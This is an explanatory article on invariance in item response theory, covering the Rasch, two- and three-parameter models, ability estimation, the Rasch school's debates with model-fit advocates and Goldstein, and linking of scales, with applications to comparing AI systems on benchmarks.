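# When ability estimates from different test items can be compared: invariance in item response theory and the evaluation of AI systems

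## Why raw scores depend on the questions, and what item response theory does about it

Item response theory is a family of statistical models for test results. Each model gives the probability that a test taker answers a question correctly, using one number for the test taker's ability and one or more numbers for the question. Psychometricians, the statisticians of educational and psychological testing, developed it from the 1950s onwards, and large programmes such as the US National Assessment of Educational Progress rely on it. Researchers have since applied it to artificial intelligence, with an AI model as the test taker and a benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as the test.

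In both psychometrics and AI evaluation, people want to compare test takers who have often answered different questions. If a statistical model can separate ability from difficulty, results from a hard test and an easy one can go on the same scale. Psychometricians call this property invariance. It holds only under certain conditions, and specialists disagree about how strict those conditions are and how often real tests meet them.

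An *item* is one question or task that gets a score, here always right or wrong. A *test taker* is whoever or whatever answers the items. In AI evaluation, the test taker is a *system*, meaning a model together with the prompts, tools and settings that its testers used.

### One score, two causes

The percentage of correct answers rises when the test taker is better or the items are easier, so ability cannot be separated from difficulty using the score alone. The psychometrician Benjamin Wright demonstrated this in a 1967 talk, *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*. He took the responses of 976 beginning law students to 48 reading comprehension items and split the items into the 24 easiest and the 24 hardest. The students averaged 17.16 correct on the easy half (72%) and 10.38 on the hard half (43%). Because the same students answered both halves of the same test, the gap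 reflects the difficulty of the items rather than a change in reading ability.

Classical test theory, the older framework, does not remove this problem. It treats an observed score as a "true score" plus random error, where the true score is the average a test taker would get over many parallel versions of the test. Averaging removes the random error but not the effect of difficulty, because parallel versions are by definition equally hard. Hambleton and Jones (1993) explain in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory* that a person's true score is lower on a difficult test and higher on an easy one, even though their ability is the same.

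Just as raw scores depend on the items, the classical measure of an item's difficulty depends on the people tested, because it is the proportion who answer correctly. Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, gives the example of an item that 30% of a weak group and 80% of a strong group might answer correctly. We can't tell from these proportions whether the item is hard or easy.

### Three models of a single item

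Item response theory starts one level down, with the item. The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960 and which most people call the Rasch model:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability of a correct answer, θ (theta) is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. P depends only on the difference between θ and b. An item's difficulty is the ability at which a test taker has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The unit of the scale is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A test taker whose ability is one logit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 88% at two logits above and 27% at one logit below.

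The two-parameter model lets items differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak test takers:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The new parameter a is the *discrimination*, which sets how steep the curve is around b. A test-taker whose ability is one logit above an item's difficulty has a 62% chance of success if a = 0.5 and an 88% chance if a = 2. Some texts include a constant of 1.7 in the formula, which only changes the units of a. This parameter seems necessary for AI benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which applies the models to safety benchmarks and counts a safe response as a correct answer, found that discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each of its eight benchmarks. Statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight.

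Multiple-choice items raise one more difficulty, since even a hopeless test taker gets some of them right. The statistician Allan Birnbaum added a floor to the curve, which makes the three-parameter model:

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The floor c is the *guessing parameter*, the chance of success that remains however low ability gets. With four equally plausible options, it would be about 0.25. The floor slightly changes the meaning of b, because the chance of success at θ = b is now halfway between c and 1, which is 62.5% in the four-option case instead of 50%.

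### Calibration, then estimation

Testers don't know any of these numbers in advance. They must estimate both the abilities and the item parameters from a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each test taker and a column for each item. Estimating the item parameters from many test takers' answers is called *calibration*.

Birnbaum's procedure, as Baker describes it, alternates between estimating the item curves and estimating the abilities. It starts with rough guesses at everyone's ability and, for each item, finds the curve that best fits the observed successes and failures. Then it treats those curves as correct and re-estimates each test taker's ability. It uses the new abilities to refit the curves, and repeats the cycle until the estimates stop changing. The program also has to fix the scale's zero and unit by convention, since the answers alone do not determine them. A common alternative,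 marginal maximum likelihood, treats the abilities as draws from a distribution, usually a normal one, and averages over it, so it can estimate the item parameters without first estimating each test taker's ability.

Calibration needs many test takers. Hambleton and Jones suggest more than 500 as a general guide, but AI evaluation tends to produce data on many items and few systems. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) use a collection they assembled from HELM, a Stanford suite of benchmarks, with 217,268 questions and only 172 models. Public leaderboards can provide more models. For example, Truong and Koyejo's second large collection has 4,416 models and 21,176 questions.

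Once the items have parameters, estimating the ability of a new test taker is a smaller job. For any candidate value of θ, the model gives the probability of each answer the test taker actually gave. Multiplying these together gives the *likelihood* of the whole set of answers, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that makes it largest. In the two-parameter model that happens where

Σ aᵢ(uᵢ − Pᵢ(θ)) = 0

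with uᵢ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In words: the estimate is the ability at which the expected successes match the actual ones, with each item weighted by its discrimination. A computer finds it by trial and correction. Baker works through a test of three items with difficulties −1, 0 and 1 and discriminations 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, on which someone gets the easiest and the hardest right and the middle one wrong. A starting guess of 1.0 predicts too many successes, so the procedure moves down to 0.23, then up to 0.32, and there it settles.

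For a fixed set of items, the ability estimate in the Rasch model depends only on the number of correct answers, because all items have equal weight. The two-parameter model weights items by their discrimination, so the estimate also depends on which items the test taker got right. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) shows two language models that each answered 83.3% of the same set of items correctly but received clearly different ability estimates. The model that did better on the harder items got the higher estimate because those items also had higher discriminations. The equation above gives no extra credit for difficulty itself. In the three-parameter model, difficulty does affect the weighting, and a weak test taker's success on a hard item counts for less because it may have been a guess. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that weighting could also reduce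 the influence of items with a wrong answer key, which plain accuracy counts as much as any other item.

### A worked comparison

Suppose 200 items are already calibrated on one Rasch scale. Half have difficulty −0.39 and half have difficulty 1.41. System A answers the easier half and gets 80% right. System B answers the harder half and gets 60% right. Which system is more able?

With equal difficulties there is no need for trial and correction. The expected proportion correct has to equal the observed proportion p, and solving the Rasch formula for θ gives

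θ = b + ln(p / (1 − p))

For A, the odds of success are 80 to 20, or 4, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Adding the difficulty, −0.39, gives 1.00. For B, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41. Adding the difficulty, 1.41, gives 1.82.

The precision of these estimates depends on the statistical *information* from the items. Under the Rasch model, each item contributes P(1 − P), and the standard error of the estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. A's hundred items give 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16, so its standard error is 1/√16 = 0.25. B's give 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24, so its standard error is 1/√24, or about 0.20.

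| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of its 100 items | −0.39 | 1.41 |
| Percentage correct | 80% | 60% |
| Log-odds of success | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| Estimated ability (logits) | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| Information | 16 | 24 |
| Standard error | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Expected score on the other system's items | 40% | 90% |

B is ahead by 0.82 logits despite a score 20 points lower. The standard error of the difference is √(1/16 + 1/24), or about 0.32, so the lead is roughly two and a half standard errors and unlikely to be luck. The last row shows the scores the model predicts if the two systems swapped tests, and B would score higher than A on either set. Giving A some of the harder items would be one way to check the result.

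The doubt would be reasonable, because B's lead depends heavily on the calibration. A's log-odds are 0.98 higher than B's. B comes out ahead only because its items are estimated to be 1.80 logits harder, and if the true gap in difficulty were less than 0.98 logits, A would be the more able system. The standard errors in the table do not cover this possibility, because they include chance variation in the hundred answers but are calculated as if the difficulties were exactly right.

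Wright did much the same with the law students, whose scores on the two halves had differed by 6.78 points. After he converted the scores to logits, the average ability was 0.464 from the easy half and 0.403 from the hard half. Individual students' two estimates still differed, but by almost exactly as much as measurement error predicts. The differences, each divided by its standard error, had a standard deviation of 1.014, and measurement error alone would give 1. This is a good result, but the conditions were favorable because there was only one kind of student and one kind of item.

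### What invariance requires

Invariance means that if one item response model, with one set of item parameters on one scale, holds for all the items and test takers concerned, then a test taker's ability does not depend on which of those items it answers, and an item's parameters do not depend on which of those test takers answer it. Estimates of an ability or a parameter then differ only because of estimation error.

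The "if" contains several assumptions. One is *unidimensionality*, which means that a single trait accounts for what the answers to different items have in common. Test takers may differ in other ways, but those differences must not systematically affect their chances on these items. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that in the two-parameter model, a system with higher ability has a higher chance of success on every item. But if system A is better at programming and system B knows more history, their order depends on the mix of programming and history in the test, and no single θ for each system can be right for every mix.

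*Local independence* means that, among test takers of the same ability, success on one item does not change the probability of success on another. Answers are still correlated across test takers of different abilities, because abler ones get more items right, but local independence assumes that ability explains all of that correlation. A second trait would violate this assumption, as would five questions about one passage, because a system that misreads the passage may get all five wrong. Local independence allows the likelihood to be a simple product, and when it fails, the estimates look more precise than they are. Suppose A's hundred items were fifty pairs, with both items in a pair always right or wrong together. The information would then be 8 instead of 16, and the standard error 0.35 instead of 0.25.

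The curve must also have the right shape. Suppose all the items in the example were four-option multiple choice, with a guessing floor of 0.25 that the Rasch model ignores. Adding this floor to the model while keeping the difficulties fixed lowers the estimates to 0.62 for A and 1.28 for B. B still ranks above A, but the gap shrinks from 0.82 to 0.66. A proper recalibration would also change the difficulties.

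Finally, each item must have the same parameters for every test-taker. If B's developers had trained it on some of the questions in its test, those items would be easier for B than for another system of equal ability, and their calibrated difficulties would be wrong for B. Psychometricians call this *differential item functioning*. Baker gives a related warning about invariance, that an item's parameters may not carry over to a population for which the test is unsuitable. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) lists much the same conditions for AI models and treats each as something to establish, since fitting an item response model to the answers does not make any of them true.

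### Precision still depends on the items

Even when every assumption holds, invariance covers only the ability being estimated. How well a test estimates it is another matter, and here the choice of items counts for a great deal. For the two-parameter model the information formula is

I(θ) = Σ aᵢ² Pᵢ(θ)(1 − Pᵢ(θ)),  with standard error 1/√I(θ)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so an item gives the most information about test takers whose ability is close to its difficulty. We learn little from seeing a strong system pass items that it was nearly certain to pass. A hundred Rasch items whose difficulty exactly matches a system's ability give a standard error of 0.20, the smallest possible with a hundred such items (B's test comes very close). If the items are two logits away from the system's ability, the standard error is 0.31; at four logits it is 0.75.

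The formula for an item's information includes the square of its discrimination, a. When ability equals item difficulty, an item with a = 2 therefore gives four times the information of an item with a = 1. But its curve flattens sooner, so it gives less information than the other item when ability is two logits from the difficulty. Guessing always reduces information. For an item with difficulty b = 1 and a = 1.5, and a test taker of ability 0, Baker computes information of 0.34 without guessing and 0.14 with a guessing floor of 0.2.

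No single selection of items is therefore best for all systems. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) ranked the items of MGSM, a benchmark of school mathematics problems in several languages, by how much information they give at different abilities, and kept the top half each time. Under the two-parameter model, the halves chosen for abilities −1 and +1 shared fewer than 40% of their items, whereas two random halves would share about 50%.

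The problem is worst at the top of the scale, when strong AI systems take old benchmarks. A system of ability 5 would answer all hundred of A's items correctly about 63% of the time. When it does, the maximum likelihood estimate of its ability is infinite, because a higher θ always fits a perfect score better. Many programs avoid this by adding a prior, an assumption about which abilities are plausible before any answers come in. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With that prior, a perfect score on A's items gives an estimate of about 3.1, whether the system's ability is 4 or 8.

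## The Rasch view: invariance is a requirement that the data must meet

When test data don't meet the conditions for invariance, most statisticians look for a more flexible model, but Georg Rasch, Benjamin Wright and their successors keep the model and change the test. In their view, a comparison of two test takers should not depend on which items they answered, and data that don't meet this requirement do not yet count as measurement. Fisher (2010), in *IRT and Confusion about Rasch Measurement*, calls item response theory descriptive and Rasch analysis prescriptive.

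### From reading errors to specific objectivity

Rasch came to this position through a practical problem, recounted in *On Specific Objectivity* (Rasch, 1977). In 1951 the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how reading ability had developed in 125 young adults who had received extra teaching at school. Their records held years of reading tests, but the texts had become harder as the pupils improved, so the error counts were not comparable. To connect the texts, Rasch had about 500 other pupils read two or three of them each. The number of errors a pupil made in one text was roughly proportional to the number in the next. Rasch therefore modelled the expected number of errors as the product of the pupil's weakness and the text's difficulty, which makes the ratio between two pupils' expected errors the same on every text.

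In 1959 Rasch explained the model to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch. If we know a reader's total over two texts, the probability of any particular split between them depends only on the texts. Frisch was struck that the number describing the person did not appear in this formula, and he kept coming back to it during their talk. Rasch understood Frisch's reaction, and the importance of this property, only some days later. He then asked which other models have it.

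Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, stated invariance as four requirements. A comparison of two people should not depend on which items they answered or who else took the test, and a comparison of two items should not depend on who answered them or which other items were in the test. Percentile ranks fail these requirements because they depend on who else took the test. In Wright's example, the same score is at the 80th percentile among college men and the 90th among high school seniors.

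Rasch called comparisons that meet these requirements *specifically objective*. They are objective because they depend only on the two things compared and their observed reactions. "Specific" means that the claim covers only a *frame of reference*, a stated collection of test takers, items and possible responses. The comparison may fail for a new kind of item, so it has to be checked there.

*On Specific Objectivity* illustrates this with two ashtrays dropped from six heights. Both survive the two lowest falls and both break in the two highest, while only the heavy one survives the two in the middle. "The heavy ashtray is more solid" is therefore a local comparison, true only at the two middle heights, whereas "the heavy ashtray is at least as solid" is true at all six.

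### Why the difficulty cancels

For right-or-wrong items, the Rasch model meets the requirements through a short piece of algebra. Suppose two test takers with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ answer the same item of difficulty b. If both succeed or both fail, the item does not separate them. That leaves two outcomes, with probabilities

P(only the first is right) = exp(θ₁ − b) / D

P(only the second is right) = exp(θ₂ − b) / D

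where D = (1 + exp(θ₁ − b))(1 + exp(θ₂ − b)). To get the chance that it was the first, given that exactly one was right, we divide the first probability by the sum of the two. D cancels, and so does the factor exp(−b):

P(it was the first | exactly one is right) = exp(θ₁) / (exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂))

The item's difficulty cancels out. When systems A and B from the worked comparison, with abilities 1.00 and 1.82, answer the same item and exactly one succeeds, the chance that it is B is always 69%. Difficulty does affect how often exactly one succeeds. This would happen on about 26% of the items with difficulty −0.39 and 52% of those with difficulty 1.41, so the harder set gives more evidence about the difference between the two abilities.

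The same cancellation works for one test taker and several items. If someone answers exactly one of two items correctly, and their difficulties are 0 and 1, the chance that it was the easier one is 73% whatever the person's ability. In general, write u for a pattern of right and wrong answers, with uᵢ equal to 1 or 0, and r for the number right. Then

P(u | r) = exp(−Σ uᵢbᵢ) / γᵣ

where γᵣ is the sum of exp(−Σ uᵢbᵢ) over every pattern with r right answers. Ability has dropped out, so once we know the total score, the pattern tells us nothing more about ability. Statisticians say that the total is *sufficient* for ability.

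Sufficiency lets testers calibrate items by maximising this conditional probability, without assuming anything about how ability is distributed among the people in the sample. It also lets them check the model before estimating anything. Rasch showed that if the model holds, every table of ones and zeros with the same row and column totals is equally probable. A real table that looks unusual among these counts against the model, whatever the abilities and difficulties are.

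### What unequal discriminations do

In the two-parameter model, the same steps give odds that depend on the item's discrimination a. If exactly one of the two is right, the odds that it was the first are exp(a(θ₁ − θ₂)). A and B are 0.82 logits apart, so if only one of them succeeds, the chance that it is B is 60% on an item with a = 0.5 and 84% on an item with a = 2. B is the favourite on every item, but its advantage grows with the item's discrimination. A guessing floor makes the difficulty matter too. With a floor of 0.25 and equal discriminations of 1, that chance is 69% at difficulty −0.39 but only 55% at difficulty 4, where most successes are guesses.

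Unequal discrimination affects the order of the items more. Suppose one item has discrimination a = 0.5 and difficulty b = 0, and another has a = 2 and b = 0.5. A test taker of ability −1 has a 38% chance of answering the first correctly and a 5% chance on the second. At ability 2 the chances are 73% and 95%. The two items' curves cross, so the item that is easier for the weaker test taker is harder for the stronger one. Fisher holds that crossing curves are never an appropriate model for right-or-wrong items, because the order of difficulty is part of the test's intended meaning. Wright called discrimination "fatal to objectivity" as a parameter in the final model, though useful for screening items beforehand.

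If the discriminations are known, a supporter of the two-parameter model can answer that we know how they enter the formula and can divide them out. In practice they have to be estimated from the same answers. The sufficient statistic is then a weighted total whose weights are estimates, so we can no longer simply condition on an observed count.

### Other models also separate ability from difficulty

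Wright made a stronger claim as well, that for right-or-wrong answers only the Rasch model gives both item-free measurement of people and person-free calibration of items. Tutz (2024), in *Invariance of comparisons*, shows that this is too strong. Consider any model of the form P = F(θ − b), where F is a strictly rising curve that all the items share. If P₁ and P₂ are two test takers' chances on the same item, then

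F⁻¹(P₁) − F⁻¹(P₂) = θ₁ − θ₂

and the item has disappeared again. The Rasch model is the case where F is the logistic curve. The normal-ogive model, which uses the cumulative normal curve, has the same property, and in applications the two usually fit about equally well. It would be odd if one of them allowed invariant comparisons and the other did not.

A theorem in *On Specific Objectivity* supports the same conclusion. It applies when each meeting of an object and an "agent" (here, a test taker and an item) has one fixed numerical result. Under smoothness conditions, comparisons are specifically objective exactly when the result can be rescaled into a sum of one number for the object and one for the agent. If we take the probability of success as the result, the normal-ogive model meets this condition.

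But a tester sees ones and zeros rather than probabilities, and F⁻¹ is infinite at both 0 and 1. The Rasch model avoids this problem by using total scores, which are sufficient statistics only when the curve is logistic. Tutz instead moves the ones and zeros slightly inwards, then compares items in pairs by counting the test takers who got one right and the other wrong. The method recovered item difficulties well under normal-ogive and even lopsided curves. When the simulated data followed the Rasch model, with 100 test takers and six items, the usual conditional estimates were off by 0.23 on average, against 0.25 to 0.27 for two pairwise methods. Tutz's method does need ability estimates at one step, to set the unit of the scale.

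So the Rasch model is still convenient and efficient to estimate, but it is not the only model that allows separation. Tutz's wider class is little help when items differ in discrimination, because all its items share one curve. For such items, Tutz points to a 1995 proposal by Irtel that compares three test takers at once. On a two-parameter item, the log-odds gaps between them are a(θ₁ − θ₂) and a(θ₂ − θ₃), and the ratio of these gaps contains neither a nor b.

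The sample still affects how accurate "sample-free" estimates are, although the term is often misread to mean otherwise. The test takers' abilities drop out of the formula, but in the same simulations, the average error of the conditional estimates from 80 test takers rose from 0.26 to 0.37 when the sample came from a much abler population.

### Wright's test on the law students

Wright's main evidence that real data can meet the requirement came from the law students' reading test. Besides comparing the easy items with the hard ones, Wright calibrated the test separately on the 325 weakest students, who all scored 23 or below out of 48, and the 303 strongest, who all scored 33 or above. Because the two groups had no scores in common, percentile tables made from them do not overlap, but the two Rasch calibrations gave almost the same conversion from scores to abilities.

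Nobody had designed this test to fit the model. Its items were multiple choice with five options, came in groups about shared passages, and differed considerably in discrimination. Wright took the result as a sign that the model tolerates considerable misfit. Still, the two student groups' conversion curves differed slightly but systematically, and the average ability estimate was slightly higher from the easy items than from the hard ones, by 0.061 logits, or about two and a half standard errors. After Wright divided each student's difference by its measurement error, the average fell to 0.003, which suggests that the gap came mostly from students with extreme scores, whose estimates are least precise.

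Splitting items by difficulty would miss a second trait that affected easy and hard items equally, though, because both halves would contain the same mixture of traits and would agree. Rasch analysts now choose the split to expose such a trait. *Rasch analysis of the self-reported PedsQL™ 4.0 Generic Core Scales*, a study of a quality-of-life questionnaire for children, looked for patterns in the residuals, which are the differences between the answers and the model's predictions. It took the two sets of items whose residual patterns differed most, estimated each child's position from each set and tested whether the two estimates differed. Chance alone would produce a significant difference for about 5% of children. If the share is clearly higher, the analyst rejects the assumption of a single trait. *Measurement properties of the Inflammatory Rasch-built Overall Disability Scale (I-RODS)*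 used much the same check on patients.

### Discarding the items that do not fit

When items fail, the Rasch school revises or removes them. Wright advised test writers to devise wrong options that make guessing rare, try the items out, and keep those that discriminate equally. *A Procedure for Sample-Free Item Analysis* gives a statistical test for finding "bad" items.

Removing items that misfit the model can change what the test measures. For example, a mathematics test might have 70 algebra items and 30 geometry items, and be taken by pupils who differ in how much geometry they have learned. The estimated ability depends mostly on the algebra items, so responses to the geometry items follow it less closely, and a fit test flags those items. Once they are removed, the remaining items may fit together well, but the test has become an algebra test. A Rasch analyst could reply that it should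 then be called one, and that geometry should have its own scale. That is a fair answer if someone reads the discarded items and renames the test, but neither step is part of calculating a fit statistic.

Discarding misfitting items can also remove some that measure the right thing. *The One-Parameter Logistic Model Can Be True With Zero Probability* (2025) warns against removing items for misfit even when a single dimension underlies the test. Items would have exactly equal discriminations only by coincidence, so an item may misfit because it measures the same trait more sharply than the others. Such an item carries more information, and classical test analysts would have favoured it.

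*Historic Misunderstandings of the Rasch Model* replies that no set of items ever has equal discriminations and that similar ones are enough. Wright's results support this for one reading test. The reply is less reassuring for the AI safety benchmarks mentioned earlier, whose discriminations varied roughly tenfold. If a ranged from 0.3 to 3, then in cases where only one of the two succeeds, the chance that it is B would range from 56% to 92%. A Rasch analyst would have to discard many of those items or stop claiming to measure with them.

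Linacre and Fisher, in *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, add that every kind of test analysis constructs and modifies its data, and that Rasch analysts are more methodical and open about it. This is a reasonable defence of selecting items, but it does not show that the remaining items still cover the subject.

### Goldstein's objection

The British statistician Harvey Goldstein took the objection about content furthest. At the time, a government body, the Assessment of Performance Unit, had proposed to monitor English schools with a bank of Rasch-calibrated items. *Consequences of Using the Rasch Model for Educational Assessment* (Goldstein, 1979) argued that the model imposes a single dimension on attainments that have several. The usual tests of fit compared the Rasch model with the two-parameter model, which also assumes one ability, so they were unlikely to detect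 a second. Schools also teach topics in different orders and with different aims, so there is no reason to expect the same items to be hard for every child. Analysts who discard the items that behave differently are therefore defining attainment in arithmetic by which items fit the model.

A good fit also does not prove that the items measure anything. Goldstein cites a demonstration by Robert Wood that random events can fit the Rasch model very well. For example, if a fair coin toss decides whether each answer is right, the model holds exactly, with all abilities and difficulties equal.

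The Rasch school concedes part of this. *Rasch Measures and Unidimensionality* argues that the measures are always one-dimensional because the model forces them to be, but that they may not reflect the trait the tester had in mind. Its example is an arithmetic test on which half of a thousand children answer carefully and half guess. Testers therefore need an argument about the test's content as well as evidence that the data fit the model. The school can better answer the charge that nobody can detect a second dimension today than it could in 1979, because checks like the one on the children's questionnaire look for one.

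Goldstein also saw a contradiction in the item bank. The bank was supposed to allow comparisons over decades, with new items replacing outdated ones. But if one item suits 1975 better and another suits 1980 better, their relative difficulty has changed, so by definition they cannot both belong to one Rasch scale covering the whole period. A bank could retire such items and rely on those that kept their relative difficulties. This helps only if the stable items can be identified, and the answers alone may not be enough to identify them. If one group of items becomes harder relative to another, either group may have changed.

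The underlying disagreement is about what to do with a test that mixes traits. Wright, in a 1977 article that Goldstein quotes, held that items without a common trait are a mixture of variables, with no unique way to know how to use them to measure anything. Goldstein thought a mixture could be useful if educators chose its contents and weights openly, much as statisticians choose the goods in a retail price index. For example, if educators decided that "new" and traditional mathematics matter equally, each could make up half of an arithmetic test. Goldstein accepted that this meant giving up absolute comparisons over time. One could still compare regions in 1950 on a test suited to 1950, compare them again in 1980 on a test suited to 1980, and ask whether the differences between regions had changed.

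## The model-fit view: invariance holds for any item response model that fits

When items differ in discrimination, or people can guess the answers, most psychometricians keep the items and add parameters to the model (a for discrimination, c for guessing). They never accepted that a test with unequal discriminations has to change. On this view, invariance holds for every item response model that fits the answers.

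### Fitting the model to the items

The leading figure here was Frederic Lord, a statistician at the Educational Testing Service. According to *Item Response Theory* (Hambleton, 1994), Lord knew an equivalent of Rasch's model in 1952, eight years before Rasch published it, but rejected it as unsuitable for multiple-choice items. Lord put off most of this research for fifteen years, until he could estimate the three-parameter model he thought such items needed. By 1994, the main American admissions tests for colleges, graduate schools and law schools used that model.

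Hambleton objects that the Rasch school fits the data to the model, whereas scientists normally revise a model that does not fit the data. Rasch's 1960 book supports his view: "Models should not be true, but it is important that they are applicable." The sufficiency of the total score does not settle the matter either, because the total score is sufficient only when the Rasch model holds.

A small calculation shows how invariance can survive unequal discriminations. Take one item with a = 0.5 and b = 0, and another with a = 2 and b = 0.5. A test taker of ability 1 has a 62% chance on the first and a 73% chance on the second. Solving the two-parameter formula for ability gives

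θ = b + ln(P / (1 − P)) / a

which is 0 + 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the first item and 0.5 + 1/2 = 1 for the second. The two items agree. If we had wrongly assumed a = 1 for both, the same percentages would have given abilities of 0.5 and 1.5. So a model with discriminations delivers invariance here and the Rasch model does not, because only the first one is true of these items.

The Rasch school's objection that someone has to estimate the discrimination parameter *a* still stands. Lord and Hambleton answer that a large enough calibration sample makes the estimates of *a* good enough to use. That is an empirical claim, and it will hold better for a national admissions test than for a benchmark that forty AI systems have taken.

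### Invariant parameters, variable estimates

Lord insisted that invariance is a property of a model's parameters, not of their estimates. Hambleton explains the difference with a regression line. Suppose Y equals X plus random error with a standard deviation of 1. The slope is 1 whichever part of the range of X we sample, but the correlation between X and Y depends on how spread out X is. It is 0.89 if X has a standard deviation of 2, and 0.45 if X has a standard deviation of 0.5. Difficulty in an item response model is like the slope, and the percentage of people who get an item right is more like the correlation.

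A narrow sample gives a poor estimate of the slope, even though the slope is the same. The same is true of item difficulty. Suppose 500 people of ability −1 answer a Rasch item of difficulty 3. About nine will get it right, and the estimate of the difficulty will have a standard error of 0.34 even if we know everyone's ability exactly. With 500 people of ability 3, the standard error would be 0.09. Two calibrations of this item could easily differ by half a logit even if invariance holds.

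The opposite mistake is to conclude that the parameters are invariant because two sets of estimates agree. Hambleton recommends calibrating the items in two samples of different ability and plotting one set of difficulties against the other. In an example with 75 items, the points fall close to a straight line, which Hambleton takes as evidence of invariance. (A wide scatter would be harder to interpret, since either a bad model or bad estimates could cause it.) But people often reduce such a plot to its correlation, and Rupp found in *Investigations of parameter invariance in IRT models* that correlations can miss differences between whole groups of test takers.

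For example, suppose the difficulties of a test's items have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, and half the items, easy and hard alike, are 0.6 logits harder for a second group of test takers than for the first. The correlation between the two groups' difficulties is still 0.98. But if two members of the second group have equal ability, and one answers only the items that are harder for their group while the other answers only the rest, their ability estimates based on the first group's difficulties will differ by 0.6 logits. That is most of System B's lead over System A in the worked comparison.

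Rupp calls guaranteed invariance a myth. A model's formula has one difficulty parameter, b, for each item, but this is an assumption, and fitting the model doesn't make it true. Hambleton even treats invariance and model fit as equivalent concepts. If that is right, "invariance holds when the model fits" is close to a definition, and researchers still have to find out whether one set of parameters fits all the test takers and items in the comparison.

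### How much does a broken item matter?

Rupp and Zumbo (2003), in *Which Model is Best*, asked whether some models are affected less than others when invariance fails. They studied *drift*, a change in an item's difficulty from one calibration to the next, using true parameters so that sampling error could not affect the results. For each model, they computed how much a test taker's chance of answering an item correctly changes when its difficulty rises by a given amount.

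When an item's difficulty drifts, a guessing floor of c multiplies the change in the chance of success by 1 − c, other things being equal. For an item with a = 1.5 whose difficulty drifts from 0 to 0.6, the largest drop in the chance of success is 22 percentage points without guessing and 15 with a floor of 0.3. But models with and without a floor would rarely give an item the same discrimination when fitted to real answers, so the smaller drop does not by itself favour the three-parameter model.

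Neither the Rasch model nor the two-parameter model is always less affected by drift. When an item's difficulty rises by 0.8, the probability of a correct answer changes more for an item with a = 2 than for one with a = 1 if the test taker's ability is between 0.7 below and 1.5 above the original difficulty, and less outside that range. Rupp and Zumbo conclude that mathematics alone can't justify choosing one of these models over the others.

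They also found that most of the changes were small. If ten items each drift enough to lower a test taker's chance of answering correctly by 0.1, the expected score falls by one point. On System A's hundred-item test, one point corresponds to about 0.06 logits. That is reassuring for a long test with a few bad items, though Rupp and Zumbo point out that it is debatable whether this robustness is a virtue. Someone who wants to detect drift may prefer a model whose estimates are sensitive to it.

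Effects that are small on a long test can be larger elsewhere. Some items have far more influence than one item in a hundred would, because they link two scales.

### Why separate calibrations disagree

Suppose one team calibrates an item and gets a difficulty of 0, while another team calibrates the same item and gets 1. Both can be right. In the two-parameter model the chance of success depends only on a(θ − b). Now choose any positive number A and any number B, and replace

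θ by Aθ + B,  b by Ab + B,  a by a/A

The new expression is (a/A)(Aθ + B − Ab − B). B cancels, then A, which leaves a(θ − b), so every test taker has the same chance of answering each item correctly as before. We can't determine from any amount of data which set of numbers is the true one, because both predict the same answers.

The guessing parameter c does not change, because it is a probability and is not measured on the ability scale. In the Rasch model, discrimination is fixed at 1, so A must also be 1 and only the zero point of the scale can be chosen freely.

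Many calibration programs fix the scale by setting the average ability of the test takers in the sample to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The scale then depends on who was in the sample. If a second team calibrates a benchmark on stronger AI systems than the first team did, a system that appears in both samples will get a lower ability estimate in the second, even though it hasn't changed. Comparing numbers from two calibrations therefore requires finding the A and B that turn one scale into the other, which is called *linking*.

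*IRT Equating Methods* (Cook and Eignor, 1991) describes three ways of collecting data for equating. One group can take both tests. Two randomly chosen groups can take one test each, and since their abilities should have the same distribution, setting both means to 0 and both standard deviations to 1 puts the tests on the same scale. Or two different groups can take different tests that share some items, called *anchors*. The first two designs are technically simpler, but testing programmes mostly use the third, since few people will sit two long examinations and reusing a whole old test makes cheating easier.

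Calibrating all the answers together also avoids a separate linking step. Each shared item then has a single difficulty, and all the estimates are on one scale. This is often impractical for programmes that add new tests every few months, because they have to reanalyse the old data each time.

### Linking through shared items

The mean-sigma method chooses A and B so that the anchors' difficulties have the same mean and standard deviation on both scales. To bring scale Y onto scale X:

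A = SD(b on X) / SD(b on Y)

B = mean(b on X) − A × mean(b on Y)

Cook and Eignor set an exercise with three anchors, whose difficulties are 1.22, 0.06 and −0.32 on one scale and 1.23, −0.51 and −1.08 on the other. The method gives A = 1.50 and B = −0.60. The discriminations provide a check because the method does not use them. On the first scale they are 1.62, 1.28 and 1.84. Dividing these by 1.5 gives 1.08, 0.85 and 1.23, exactly the values on the second scale, although real anchors do not match this closely.

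Mean-sigma treats every difficulty estimate as equally good. It also doesn't account for trade-offs between a, b and c, which mean that two calibrations may give an item rather different parameters and still produce nearly the same curve over the abilities that matter. Other methods therefore compare the curves. Haebara's method, from 1980, measures the gap between each anchor's two curves at a range of abilities and finds the A and B that minimise the sum of the squared gaps. The Stocking-Lord method first adds the anchors' curves together within each calibration, which gives the expected score on the whole anchor set, and then minimises the squared gap between the two totals. This allows an anchor that is a little too hard to cancel out one that is a little too easy, which can't happen in Haebara's method.

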